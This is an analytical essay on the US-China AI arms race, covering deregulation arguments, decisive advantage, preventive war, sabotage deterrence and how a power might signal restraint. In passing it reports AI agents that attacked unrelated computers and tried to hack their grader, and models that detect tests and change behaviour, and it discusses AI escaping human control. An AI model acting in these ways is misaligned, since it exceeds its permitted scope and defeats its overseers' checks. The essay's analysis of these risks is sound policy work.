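AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* reaches a similar conclusion about the industry and dates the industry's use of the argument to the mid-2010s. Yujia He and Richard Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war" and trace the framing largely to officials and policy commentators who regard AI as a matter of national security. Critics in the works they reviewed add that the framing serves technology firms and defence contractors. Snyder would expect the two groups to reinforce each other, since the coalitions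 he describes join people who want a weapon with people who fear an enemy.

### The race as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, studies how officials and companies use the idea of an AI race, rather than whether the race is real. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers test powerful models before release, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters argued was needed to avoid losing the race to China, but the ban did not become law.

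Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice and rejects each of them.

- A faster country gains a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- Regulation slows innovation. Abiri thinks well-designed rules often help, by reducing uncertainty for investors.
- Winning makes the country safer. Abiri argues that models released without safeguards give enemies better tools for hacking and disinformation, and later for biological weapons.

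The evidence on innovation is the thinnest of the three. Much of the research Abiri cites concerns environmental rules, and one review found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. A car maker that has to cut emissions has years to redesign an engine, while an AI company that must test a model for three months before release could lose its lead if the gap really is so short. Supporters of speed could also cite the shrinking gap as proof that the United States can't risk any delay. Abiri would reply that a lead of a few months is not worth a permanent loss of safety rules, which is reasonable if the rules work.

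In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson find politicians of both parties in Washington making the same argument. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle" developers with European-style rules, and Senator Chuck Schumer warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. Arbel and Tokson also quote Hegseth's January memorandum, which calls military AI a race and says that "speed wins". They accept that an American lead is worth having, but they object that talk of a race lets governments skip weighing costs against benefits for AI, a step they take when regulating medicines or power plants.

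Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, adds that the focus on two superpowers makes Western governments overlook other forums where countries already cooperate on shared problems.

### Can talk of a race start one?

The most serious charge against the arms race narrative is that it could start a race. Grace Werner argued in the magazine Palladium in 2024 that an AI arms race is not inevitable, and Rendall and colleagues cite her as warning that China may feel forced to race if the narrative takes hold. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race could set off a security dilemma, in which China would respond to an American build-up and Americans would take that response as proof that the race was real all along.

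Scharre notes that fears about French work on poison gas helped push Germany to develop chemical weapons in the First World War. Both sides then suffered from them, and neither gained a significant military advantage.

There is little direct evidence about the effects of calling AI competition an arms race. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose opening line declares a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told her that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that race rhetoric might weaken the cautious side in another country's debate.

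A bigger problem is separating the effect of words from the effect of actions. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls provoke a Chinese response and each round makes the next one harsher. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, likewise warns that American policy could provoke a conflict. But export controls would have angered Beijing even if Washington had justified them as ordinary trade policy. If the actions cause most of the harm, a government that stopped saying "race" but kept the controls would change little.

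Arbel and Tokson offer no experiment or survey to back the claim. To test it, researchers could give officials the same facts about a rival's military AI, describe the situation to half of them as a race, and ask all of them how much testing they would skip to field a system sooner. The study would also have to be repeated in China, because the argument depends on how people there react to what Americans say.

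### Does racing pay even for a selfish state?

A government that cares only about its own country might still do better to go slowly. Arbel and Tokson argue that winning is worth less than it seems, because AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing that ended the space race, and because discoveries in AI spread so fast that a leader also speeds up its rivals. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of a leader's models, a method called distillation, and Anthropic has traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to copying campaigns by three Chinese companies.

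The invented numbers from the two-country race to AGI can also show how much risk a selfish country should accept to get ahead. Coming first is again worth 100. When its rival is hurrying, a country has a 30 percent chance of coming first if it holds back and a 50 percent chance if it hurries too. A disaster is now worth 0.

| Value of coming second | Expected value of holding back | Expected value of hurrying, if no disaster follows | Largest added risk of disaster worth taking |
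|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58 | 70 | 17% |
| 80 | 86 | 90 | 4% |

If coming second is worth 40, the country should hurry unless hurrying adds more than 17 percent to the risk of disaster. If discoveries leak so readily that coming second is worth 80, the limit falls to about 4 percent. The risk from the rival's haste lowers the expected values of hurrying and of not hurrying in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the limit.

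Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, made a related argument in Time magazine in 2023. She compared AI developers to people on thin ice who can see riches on the far shore. If one of them sprints, the ice may break under everyone, so each person may do best to walk even if someone else is running. Her argument is strongest for AI that might escape human control. Faulty military software mostly hurts the army that fielded it, so the selfish case for caution is simpler there.

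AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that a state relying on dominance for its security is relying on something it can't measure, because even experts disagree about what current AI can do and nobody can be sure what a rival has in secret. This concern would apply even if AI caused no disasters.

### What defenders of the race reply

Ferguson thinks two barely controlled races are under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Many critics concede most of this. Verity Harding, who leads the Cambridge project behind the anthology, considers competition between nations over AI inevitable but objects to calling it an arms race, partly because the label encourages nationalism and leaves out middle powers such as Britain. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that Chinese companies are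 doggedly pursuing American ones but denies that the contest has a clear end. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* similarly argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. Both sides agree that there is a rivalry and disagree mainly about whether anyone can win it for good.

Defenders also point out that China has ambitions of its own. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* says Beijing sees AI as a driver of "comprehensive national power" and is building it into surveillance, manufacturing and the armed forces under one state strategy. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns that China could use the telecommunications networks and data centres it has built abroad to replace American suppliers. These aims are good evidence that the contest is not wholly imaginary. They do not show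 that China wants to reach superintelligence first, and it could pursue all of them with slightly older models.

The arms race narrative may be true even though companies profit from it. Shipbuilders pressed the British government for more battleships before 1914, and the German fleet they warned about was real. The missile gap also had eager promoters, but the Soviet lead they claimed did not exist. Claims from people with a stake in the outcome need more careful checking, and Wang's statement about Chinese spending would be hard to check because China keeps much of its military AI secret. Claims from critics of the race need the same care, since some critics want stricter regulation for other reasons.

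Competition has also had benefits. Limits on chips have pushed Chinese companies to build models that need less computing power, which makes them cheaper for everyone. Arbel and Tokson expect ordinary commercial rivalry to keep producing such gains without any talk of a race. That is plausible for chatbots, which companies can sell, but less so for expensive work that has no early customers. Congress would probably not have paid for the Moon landings without a Soviet rival, and a government that wants money for safety research, for example, might get it most easily by appealing to a race. Former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro, writing in the same anthology as Harding, draws on Japan's experience to warn that countries that grow complacent about new technology lose influence.

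### Which objections apply to armed forces?

The claim that the AI race is an American fiction applies mostly to companies building increasingly general models. Armies have compared and copied one another's weapons for centuries, and the PLA and the Pentagon study each other openly.

The argument that technological leads never last is also weaker for armed forces. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips as technologies in which the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Both depend on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a published paper. A force's experience with its own systems is similarly hard to copy, so a state could have good reason to hurry with training and field trials even if racing for a better model would be a mistake.

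Most of the rules that Abiri defends would bind companies rather than armies. But the Pentagon now buys the same models that the public uses, so if a company skips a safety test to beat a competitor, an intelligence analyst may end up using a faulty model. Hegseth has also used the race to justify waiving the department's own requirements, which fall outside the civilian laws that Abiri and the Californian legislators had in mind.

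It is less clear that race talk causes the haste, because the Pentagon cut corners on testing long before AI. One example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. No rival was about to field a similar aircraft, but schedule pressure still led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic condition during development. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

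Armed forces also accept accidents that a company could not. Accidents caused nearly 32 percent of the deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020. Scharre describes military institutions as regarding such losses as a tragic but unavoidable part of preparing for war. If an American commander has to choose between testing a system for another month and fielding it now because China may already have one, the word "race" gives him another reason to field it, in addition to the pressure of the budget calendar.

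## Does the prospect of decisive superiority change the case?

The case for waiting depends on a state that falls behind being able to catch up later. That may be impossible if the first country to build far more capable AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and can dominate its rivals for good. People who expect this are thinking mainly of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the superintelligence that might soon follow, rather than targeting software. If they are right, a careful country could lose its independence before it could benefit from others' mistakes.

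The argument needs four premises.

1. Such AI is near enough that decisions made now affect who gets it first.
2. A lead in it would bring military dominance.
3. The lead would last long enough to use.
4. The country that built the AI would keep control of it.

Someone who gives each premise a 60 percent chance, supposing that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 13 percent. That is still a lot when the loss would be permanent, so the argument can survive considerable doubt. But the harm from being wrong depends on which premise fails. If AI turns out to be far off or militarily modest, a country that raced has wasted money and perhaps alarmed its neighbours, whereas if only the premise about control is false, it has hurried towards a disaster.

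### Aschenbrenner in 2024, Amodei in 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems at an ever faster pace, and feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he thought that the United States should compete fiercely partly for safety. He reasoned that a country with a healthy lead could give up some of it to pause and make its AI safe, and that Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

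In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), shares many of these premises but wants companies to slow down. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. But he would have American companies slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" because the Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are preventing and, if they got away with it, could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

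Amodei also wants to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. But the United States can do both if the controls slow China more than its own slowdown costs it in progress. He is proposing that the United States use its lead to slow down, much as Aschenbrenner suggested, while making it harder for China to catch up.

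### Is such AI near?

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, according to Rendall and colleagues. Miles Brundage, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

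The argument about dominance depends more on how fast technology would advance after AI surpasses people at most tasks. More than half of those surveyed in 2023 saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant design still has to go through procurement, manufacturing and training. This objection applies more to weapons than to software, so a country could have superhuman AI programmers for years before it had many new aircraft.

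### Would a lead bring dominance?

Amodei compared powerful AI to a country of ten million geniuses in a data centre. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he said these geniuses could control drone swarms and analyse intelligence as well as speed up science. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AGI would make better and faster decisions than people but expects that the first state to have it would gain much less than this suggests.

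Unpredictability is an advantage in war, which limits what intelligence can do. Suppose an attacker can advance through either of two valleys and breaks through only where the defender has not placed its reserves. If the defender chooses a valley by coin toss, the attacker succeeds half the time, however intelligent it is. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which was a gamble because French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had noticed the plan sooner. A better planner might have come up with the same plan but could not have removed the risk.

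The coin toss doesn't help a defender whose reserves the attacker can see. Weisiger accepts that AI might make the battlefield transparent, but he expects countermeasures to follow, as jamming and netting followed drones in Ukraine. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so keeping the advantage depends on how fast factories can replace the losses. He also points out that a lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan.

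Nuclear weapons further limit how dominant a state could become. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a single strike, or build a perfect defence against the rival's missiles. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, and keep its launch systems off any network. An attack that destroyed 99 percent of 300 warheads would leave three, and few governments would accept the loss of three cities in exchange for victory.

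Other analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile shield. Rendall and colleagues compare guessing what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent with gorillas trying to work out how people might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning to Fearon, but it also applies to Aschenbrenner, whose argument depends on knowing that superintelligence would win.

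Even if Fearon is right, most of the democracies Amodei wants to protect have no nuclear weapons of their own. A state with far better AI might defeat one of them if it believed the country's nuclear-armed ally would stay out. A large advantage over states such as Taiwan is therefore much more likely than dominance over everyone, and it is enough to worry about.

Bauschard questions what a lead would consist of, since one country might have the best model while the other has better robots, cyber defences or trained units. Drones also need minerals, factories and energy. This objection weakens the case for American dominance more than it weakens Amodei's fear of China, because China leads in factory automation and could probably turn a lead in models into large numbers of drones more easily than the United States could.

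### Would the lead last?

A short lead could matter a lot if progress became very fast. At ten times today's pace, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the current rate. The rival would still reach the same point seven months later if it followed the same path. The leader would have to turn its discoveries into usable military forces within those months, or use them to stop the rival's project.

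Spying could shorten the lead further. American companies also unintentionally help their Chinese competitors keep up, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls "drafting". Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, use methods that others have already proved, and buy datasets after the price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

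The longer figure comes mostly from computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest gives them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds a little over three months. American companies could then give up half their computing power and lose about three months of their lead. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have no new ones to copy during that time, and the gap might barely change.

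Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to slow down. He puts its lead in computing power at about nine to one and expects that lead to grow more valuable as AI does more of the research, because more chips will mean more AI researchers. By the same reasoning, a lasting Chinese lead is unlikely while the chip shortage continues. He also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and American companies could not, or if export controls failed. Either would make American restraint riskier, so the case for pacing depends more on chip controls than its peaceful tone suggests.

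These estimates extend trends from a period when people did most AI research. Some advantage other than computing power might matter more in an intelligence explosion, and nobody has data from one.

### Would the builder keep control?

Bauschard argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when discussing China. Amodei's answer is that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are carefully preventing.

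His own evidence makes that hard to believe. The incident that alarmed him happened at OpenAI, where a group of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but their record doesn't show that they could control a far more capable system.

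Rendall and colleagues explain that the problem is difficult because training rewards an AI system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that behaves well in tests may therefore behave differently when used for something new. The best models can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. If such a system were much cleverer than its developers, they might be unable to correct it after discovering the mistake.

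Aschenbrenner answered that a leading country could gain time to solve this, and he assumed it would want to. In September 2026 President Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). A government that thinks this way may use its lead to get further ahead instead. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

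### Could going faster be safer?

In the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. The longer it lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. A faster, more open race might be safer because everyone would sooner share the same understanding of the risks. She also expects AGI to improve predictions and reduce misunderstandings between states.

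Her argument depends on whether speed makes each month more dangerous. If the chance of a war by miscalculation is 1 percent a month, the total risk is about 38 percent over four years and 21 percent over two. But if hurrying raises the monthly chance to 2.5 percent, the two-year risk is about 46 percent. These numbers are invented, but in general halving the period lowers the total risk only if the monthly risk less than doubles.

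Brundage thinks the pace itself is the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. A race also gives both sides a reason to hide their progress, while Kreps's argument depends on them being open about it. The uncertainty may also have no clear end, since a government could keep doubting its rival's abilities long after experts agreed that AGI existed.

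### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence would be dangerous even for a country that believed decisive superiority was possible, so they do not need to refute every premise of the case for racing.

A country that races for decisive superiority might be overtaken, since at most one country can win and it may not be the one that starts ahead. An American effort could also push China into a race that, judging by public evidence, it hasn't entered.

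The race might cause a war. Armies would automate more of their decisions and have less time to think in a crisis. Each side might believe it could win, because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, or because it does not know that its rival has already broken into its networks. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming attack could make a nuclear-armed state quicker to fire.

Finally, people might lose control of AI. Developers can build AI faster if they disregard safety, so a race favours those who care least about it. A race also leaves less time for safety research, makes joint research harder and encourages secrecy. A 2020 study that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one project can cause the disaster, the risk to everyone depends on the most reckless one.

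They consider loss of control a new risk because the weapons in earlier races had no goals. In the naval race between Britain and Germany, for example, each country only had to fear losing to the other. A superintelligent system whose goals conflicted with people's could become the dominant power itself, and building it first would not protect a country from that.

Fear of a rival can still make the gamble look reasonable. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such officials would have maximum enmity.

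Rendall and colleagues concede that the effect of AGI on international relations is very hard to predict, and that it might reduce misperception or help to monitor treaties. They don't claim that AI will turn against people, and quote a 2023 review which found it hard to be extremely confident either way. They also acknowledge that a worldwide limit would be difficult to verify, and that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, in which case restraint can only buy time.

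Their most practical suggestion is to share what researchers learn about controlling AI, because no country gains if its rival loses control. The United States once told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those locks did not make Soviet weapons more powerful, but a method for making AI do what its owner wants would also give Beijing the obedient AI that Amodei fears. Sharing it would reduce the risk of losing control of AI but might increase the danger from AI that Beijing does control.

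### Would a rival strike first?

Rendall and colleagues note that states have launched preventive wars, attacks meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when they feared that the rival would gain a decisive advantage. If a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate the democracies, an American lead should look equally threatening to China. A 2025 FP Analytics report, which Bauschard cites, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought AGI was close. Taiwan's chip factories would make it an obvious target.

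A simplified calculation shows what a worried government would have to believe to justify attacking the leading state's data centres. Suppose the government's present position is worth 100, domination by the leading state is worth 20, and nuclear war is worth 0. An attack has a 20 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. If it doesn't, it stops the project for good with probability *s*. If *p* is the chance that the leading state would otherwise become dominant, waiting is worth 100 − 80*p*, and attacking is worth 0.8 × [100 − 80*p*(1 − *s*)].

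| Chance that the attack stops the project (*s*) | How likely domination must look before attacking pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | Attacking never pays |
| 30% | More than 57% |
| 80% | More than 30% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 10 percent instead of 20, the middle threshold would fall from 57 to 34 percent. The calculation leaves out retaliation short of nuclear war, and including it would raise all the thresholds.

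There are good reasons to think that governments will stay below these thresholds. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts, including Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, who doubt that either power would attack a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would keep *p* low, and cyberattacks might not do lasting damage, which would keep *s* low. The argument about harmless activity is weakest if an intelligence explosion becomes visible, because the activity would no longer look harmless. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again to avoid permanent subordination.

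Weisiger also expects preventive war to be unlikely, provided leaders share his view of how little AGI would change. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, explains that leaders' beliefs matter because a government that fears a disarming strike may attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Public claims about dominance can therefore raise the danger even when they are wrong. After Amodei's essay appeared, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Chinese officials are clearly reading such claims, though neither response suggests that China is preparing to attack.

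### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert means and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Because each state knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying.

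The proposal needs a clear point at which sabotage becomes justified, and AI may not offer one. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but from outside, a data centre training a successor model looks much like one answering users' questions. A rival might therefore wait too long for certainty, or attack an ordinary commercial project on suspicion. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whom Rendall and colleagues also cite, argue that mutual sabotage probably won't work.

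Mueller's first way to prevent attacks is to hide and harden AGI facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, which means lowering *s* in the table. This conflicts with the proposal, because deterrence by sabotage works only while *s* stays high. A state that could protect its data centres would have no reason to fear the threat. But a high *s* also makes an attack tempting to a frightened government. Cold War deterrence rested on cities that neither side could defend, and attacking them would not have removed the danger, whereas destroying a rival's data centres might.

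Beall (2025) told a House committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He still wanted the United States to outcompete China commercially and militarily, and proposed limiting any deal to superintelligence. The distinction between the race to superintelligence and ordinary military competition matters for armed forces too, because decisive superiority, if it is possible, will come from chips, research and control over very capable models. An army that fields a half-tested targeting program a year early does almost nothing to secure that superiority.

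## How could a great power show restraint that its rivals believe?

A government that wants to hold back also has to persuade its rivals that it will, because they may arm or attack if they expect it to exploit its superiority later. Verbal assurances do little, since a government with aggressive plans would offer the same ones. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make its restraint more believable. They consider AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work, and the fear that if only the American government had it, that government could "trample" other countries, meaning end their independence. They define restraint as deciding not to trample rivals even when it would be easy.

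They think it is far from clear that AI could make any state so dominant. But a rival that believed it could might start a preventive war, which would badly hurt the United States even if it won. They argue only that restraint should be weighed against other ways to prevent such a war, and they argue this for the sake of America's security, not China's. They also point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

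### Four costly signals and a guarantee

A commitment is a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and it is credible if rivals believe the state will keep it. A state can make a pledge more credible by revealing what it really wants, or by changing its own situation so that it would no longer benefit from breaking the pledge. Costly signals, which work because their downsides would deter a state with bad intentions, can do either. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds by when the state bears these downsides and whether its later conduct affects them.

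| Signal | When the state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly vows to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face by breaking the vow |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | The government spends heavily on research into making AI models obey written limits |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The government keeps paying for that research every year |
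| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers the payment by keeping its promise | The United States places AI chips in a country that can seize them if it attacks |

A foreclosure guarantee goes further and makes the forbidden act extremely difficult or impossible. For example, the United States might build only AI models that refuse to help design weapons for a disarming attack, even when American officials ask. Rivals who were sure of this would not have to fear that the models would help design such weapons, even if the president wanted them to.

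### Why the size of the penalty matters

In Patell and Guest's model, one state decides whether to publicly promise restraint, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the first state gains overwhelming superiority and chooses whether to use it.

The promise restrains a state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. Suppose the penalty is 10. A state that would gain 6 by trampling its rival keeps its word, because breaking it would leave the state 4 worse off. But a state that would gain 50 breaks the promise and still ends up 40 better off, so restraining it would take a penalty of 50 or more.

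The rival can learn almost nothing from the promise about which kind of state it faces, because an aggressive state would also make it to avoid being attacked. But if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough, the rival doesn't need to know. The one exception in the model is a state so afraid of being overtaken later that it would rather fight at once than make a promise it would have to keep.

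Sunk costs are a worse signal of restraint. Suppose each state would lose 20 in a war. A peaceful state would give up as much as 20 to avoid it, while an aggressive state would give up as much as 70, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the peaceful one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Costly signals usually work because states with bad intentions are less willing to send them, but here the aggressive state is more willing.

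### Power that grows and intentions that change

Patell and Guest name two obstacles to any such promise. One is the power shift problem, in which a state makes its promise while fairly weak but has to keep it when far stronger. In the example, the gain from breaking the promise might grow from 6 to 50 while the penalty stayed at 10. The penalty might even shrink, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an enemy if they benefit from it, and foreign governments punish liars mainly in later dealings, which a dominant state could ignore. Patell and Guest think a good reputation would still be worth something to such a state, but probably not enough to make it keep its promise.

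The other obstacle is that a state's intentions may change, which is known as the type shift problem. New leaders take office, and the same leaders may want more once they can get it. Suppose the rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 if it were dominated. Even if it trusts today's government completely, it does better to attack if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the government will turn aggressive and break its promise.

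American policy on AI talks has already shifted in this way. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks with China, but that it did not seem very interested (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Trump team changed its mind about a year later.

A large enough penalty would overcome both obstacles, since it would restrain whoever was in office. But it is hard to get a government to accept such a penalty in advance.

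A rival is easier to reassure if it is unsure of the danger. Suppose Beijing sees a 60 percent chance that AI can make a state dominant, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and an 80 percent chance that it would then abuse its power over China. Multiplied together, these give a 29 percent chance of abuse, above the 20 percent at which attacking becomes worthwhile. If American restraint lowered the last figure from 80 to 50 percent, the overall chance would fall to 18 percent. Beijing would still think a dominant United States as likely as not to abuse its power, but attacking would no longer be worthwhile. Reassurance is also easier if the rival expects to catch up, because the promise of restraint then has to hold only until it does.

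These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what Chinese leaders believe or what would reassure them. Patell and Guest reason from theories of how states bargain, so their paper is a better guide to which promises would fail than to which would work.

### What the United States could do

No single measure would be enough, so Patell and Guest suggest combining several. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons developed with AI. The president could appoint officials known for their caution about using force. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving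 members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might meet neither condition.

Some of these measures could backfire. New rules for weapons derived from AI might lead Beijing to conclude that the United States was about to acquire such weapons.

In 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for insisting on limits to the use of its models. A Chinese official could cite that dispute as a reason to doubt that written limits on American models would last.

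Patell and Guest also describe stronger measures, which they admit are far outside normal policy. Chips held abroad could stay there indefinitely, because American companies could still use them over the internet. But the number of chips Congress would accept keeping abroad might be too small to restrain a state on the verge of dominance, and that state might retake them by force. The host country could destroy the chips when an attack began, so the United States would have to strike two targets at once.

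A great power could also build weapons with technical limits on their use. Some might fire only after an enemy attack, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler discussed in 1987, but both sides would then try to fool the sensors that detect an attack. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to track its own location. The United States would also have to show that it had no large stock of weapons without such limits.

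A third option is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to US military data centres if sensors detect a US first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a somewhat similar mechanism. If one party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A false alarm that triggered the data-centre switch, however, could cripple US defences.

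Foreclosure guarantees would be the most reassuring, but nobody can yet make AI models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that every known American model had the limits and that no secret model existed. Even a model without dangerous skills could contribute to ordinary science that later produced weapons, or help build a successor without the limits.

### Rules and declarations that exist

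Governments have so far adopted much weaker measures. None imposes an agreed penalty, and each leaves rivals with little to check.

| Measure | What it binds | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | The US armed forces, to senior review of certain weapons | The published text, but not how strict the reviews are |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both governments, politically, to human control | Almost nothing inside the other's command system |
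| Summit declarations on military AI | Countries that endorse them, politically, to broad principles | Who endorsed them |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments, to set up a means of contact | Whether the other side reports incidents that become known anyway |

Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department that wrote it can change it. Since January 2026, a Pentagon board has had the power to waive internal requirements not set by statute. The directive's review could still stop a badly tested weapon, which would protect American soldiers whatever China believes.

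At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally" treat American proposals for limits as a trap. The two governments nonetheless reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, while Stokes (2025), of the think tank CNAS, describes it more narrowly as maintaining human control over the weapons. Under the narrower reading, AI could still supply the warnings that people act on when deciding whether to launch. Stokes wants the two governments to work out how to implement and verify the pledge and to bring in other nuclear powers. Britain and France have already made similar statements.

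The United States and China have become less willing to endorse the documents produced at international summits on responsible military AI. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document agreed in Seoul in 2024, and neither country signed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. These texts are not legally binding, so a refusal to sign is weak evidence of how an army will behave. But it still gives rivals another reason to doubt a government's restraint, because signing would have posed only a small risk to its reputation.

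### The talks between Trump and Xi

The Trump administration became interested in talks with China after Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model, whose ability to find software flaws alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The Chinese text uses "AI", while the White House text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

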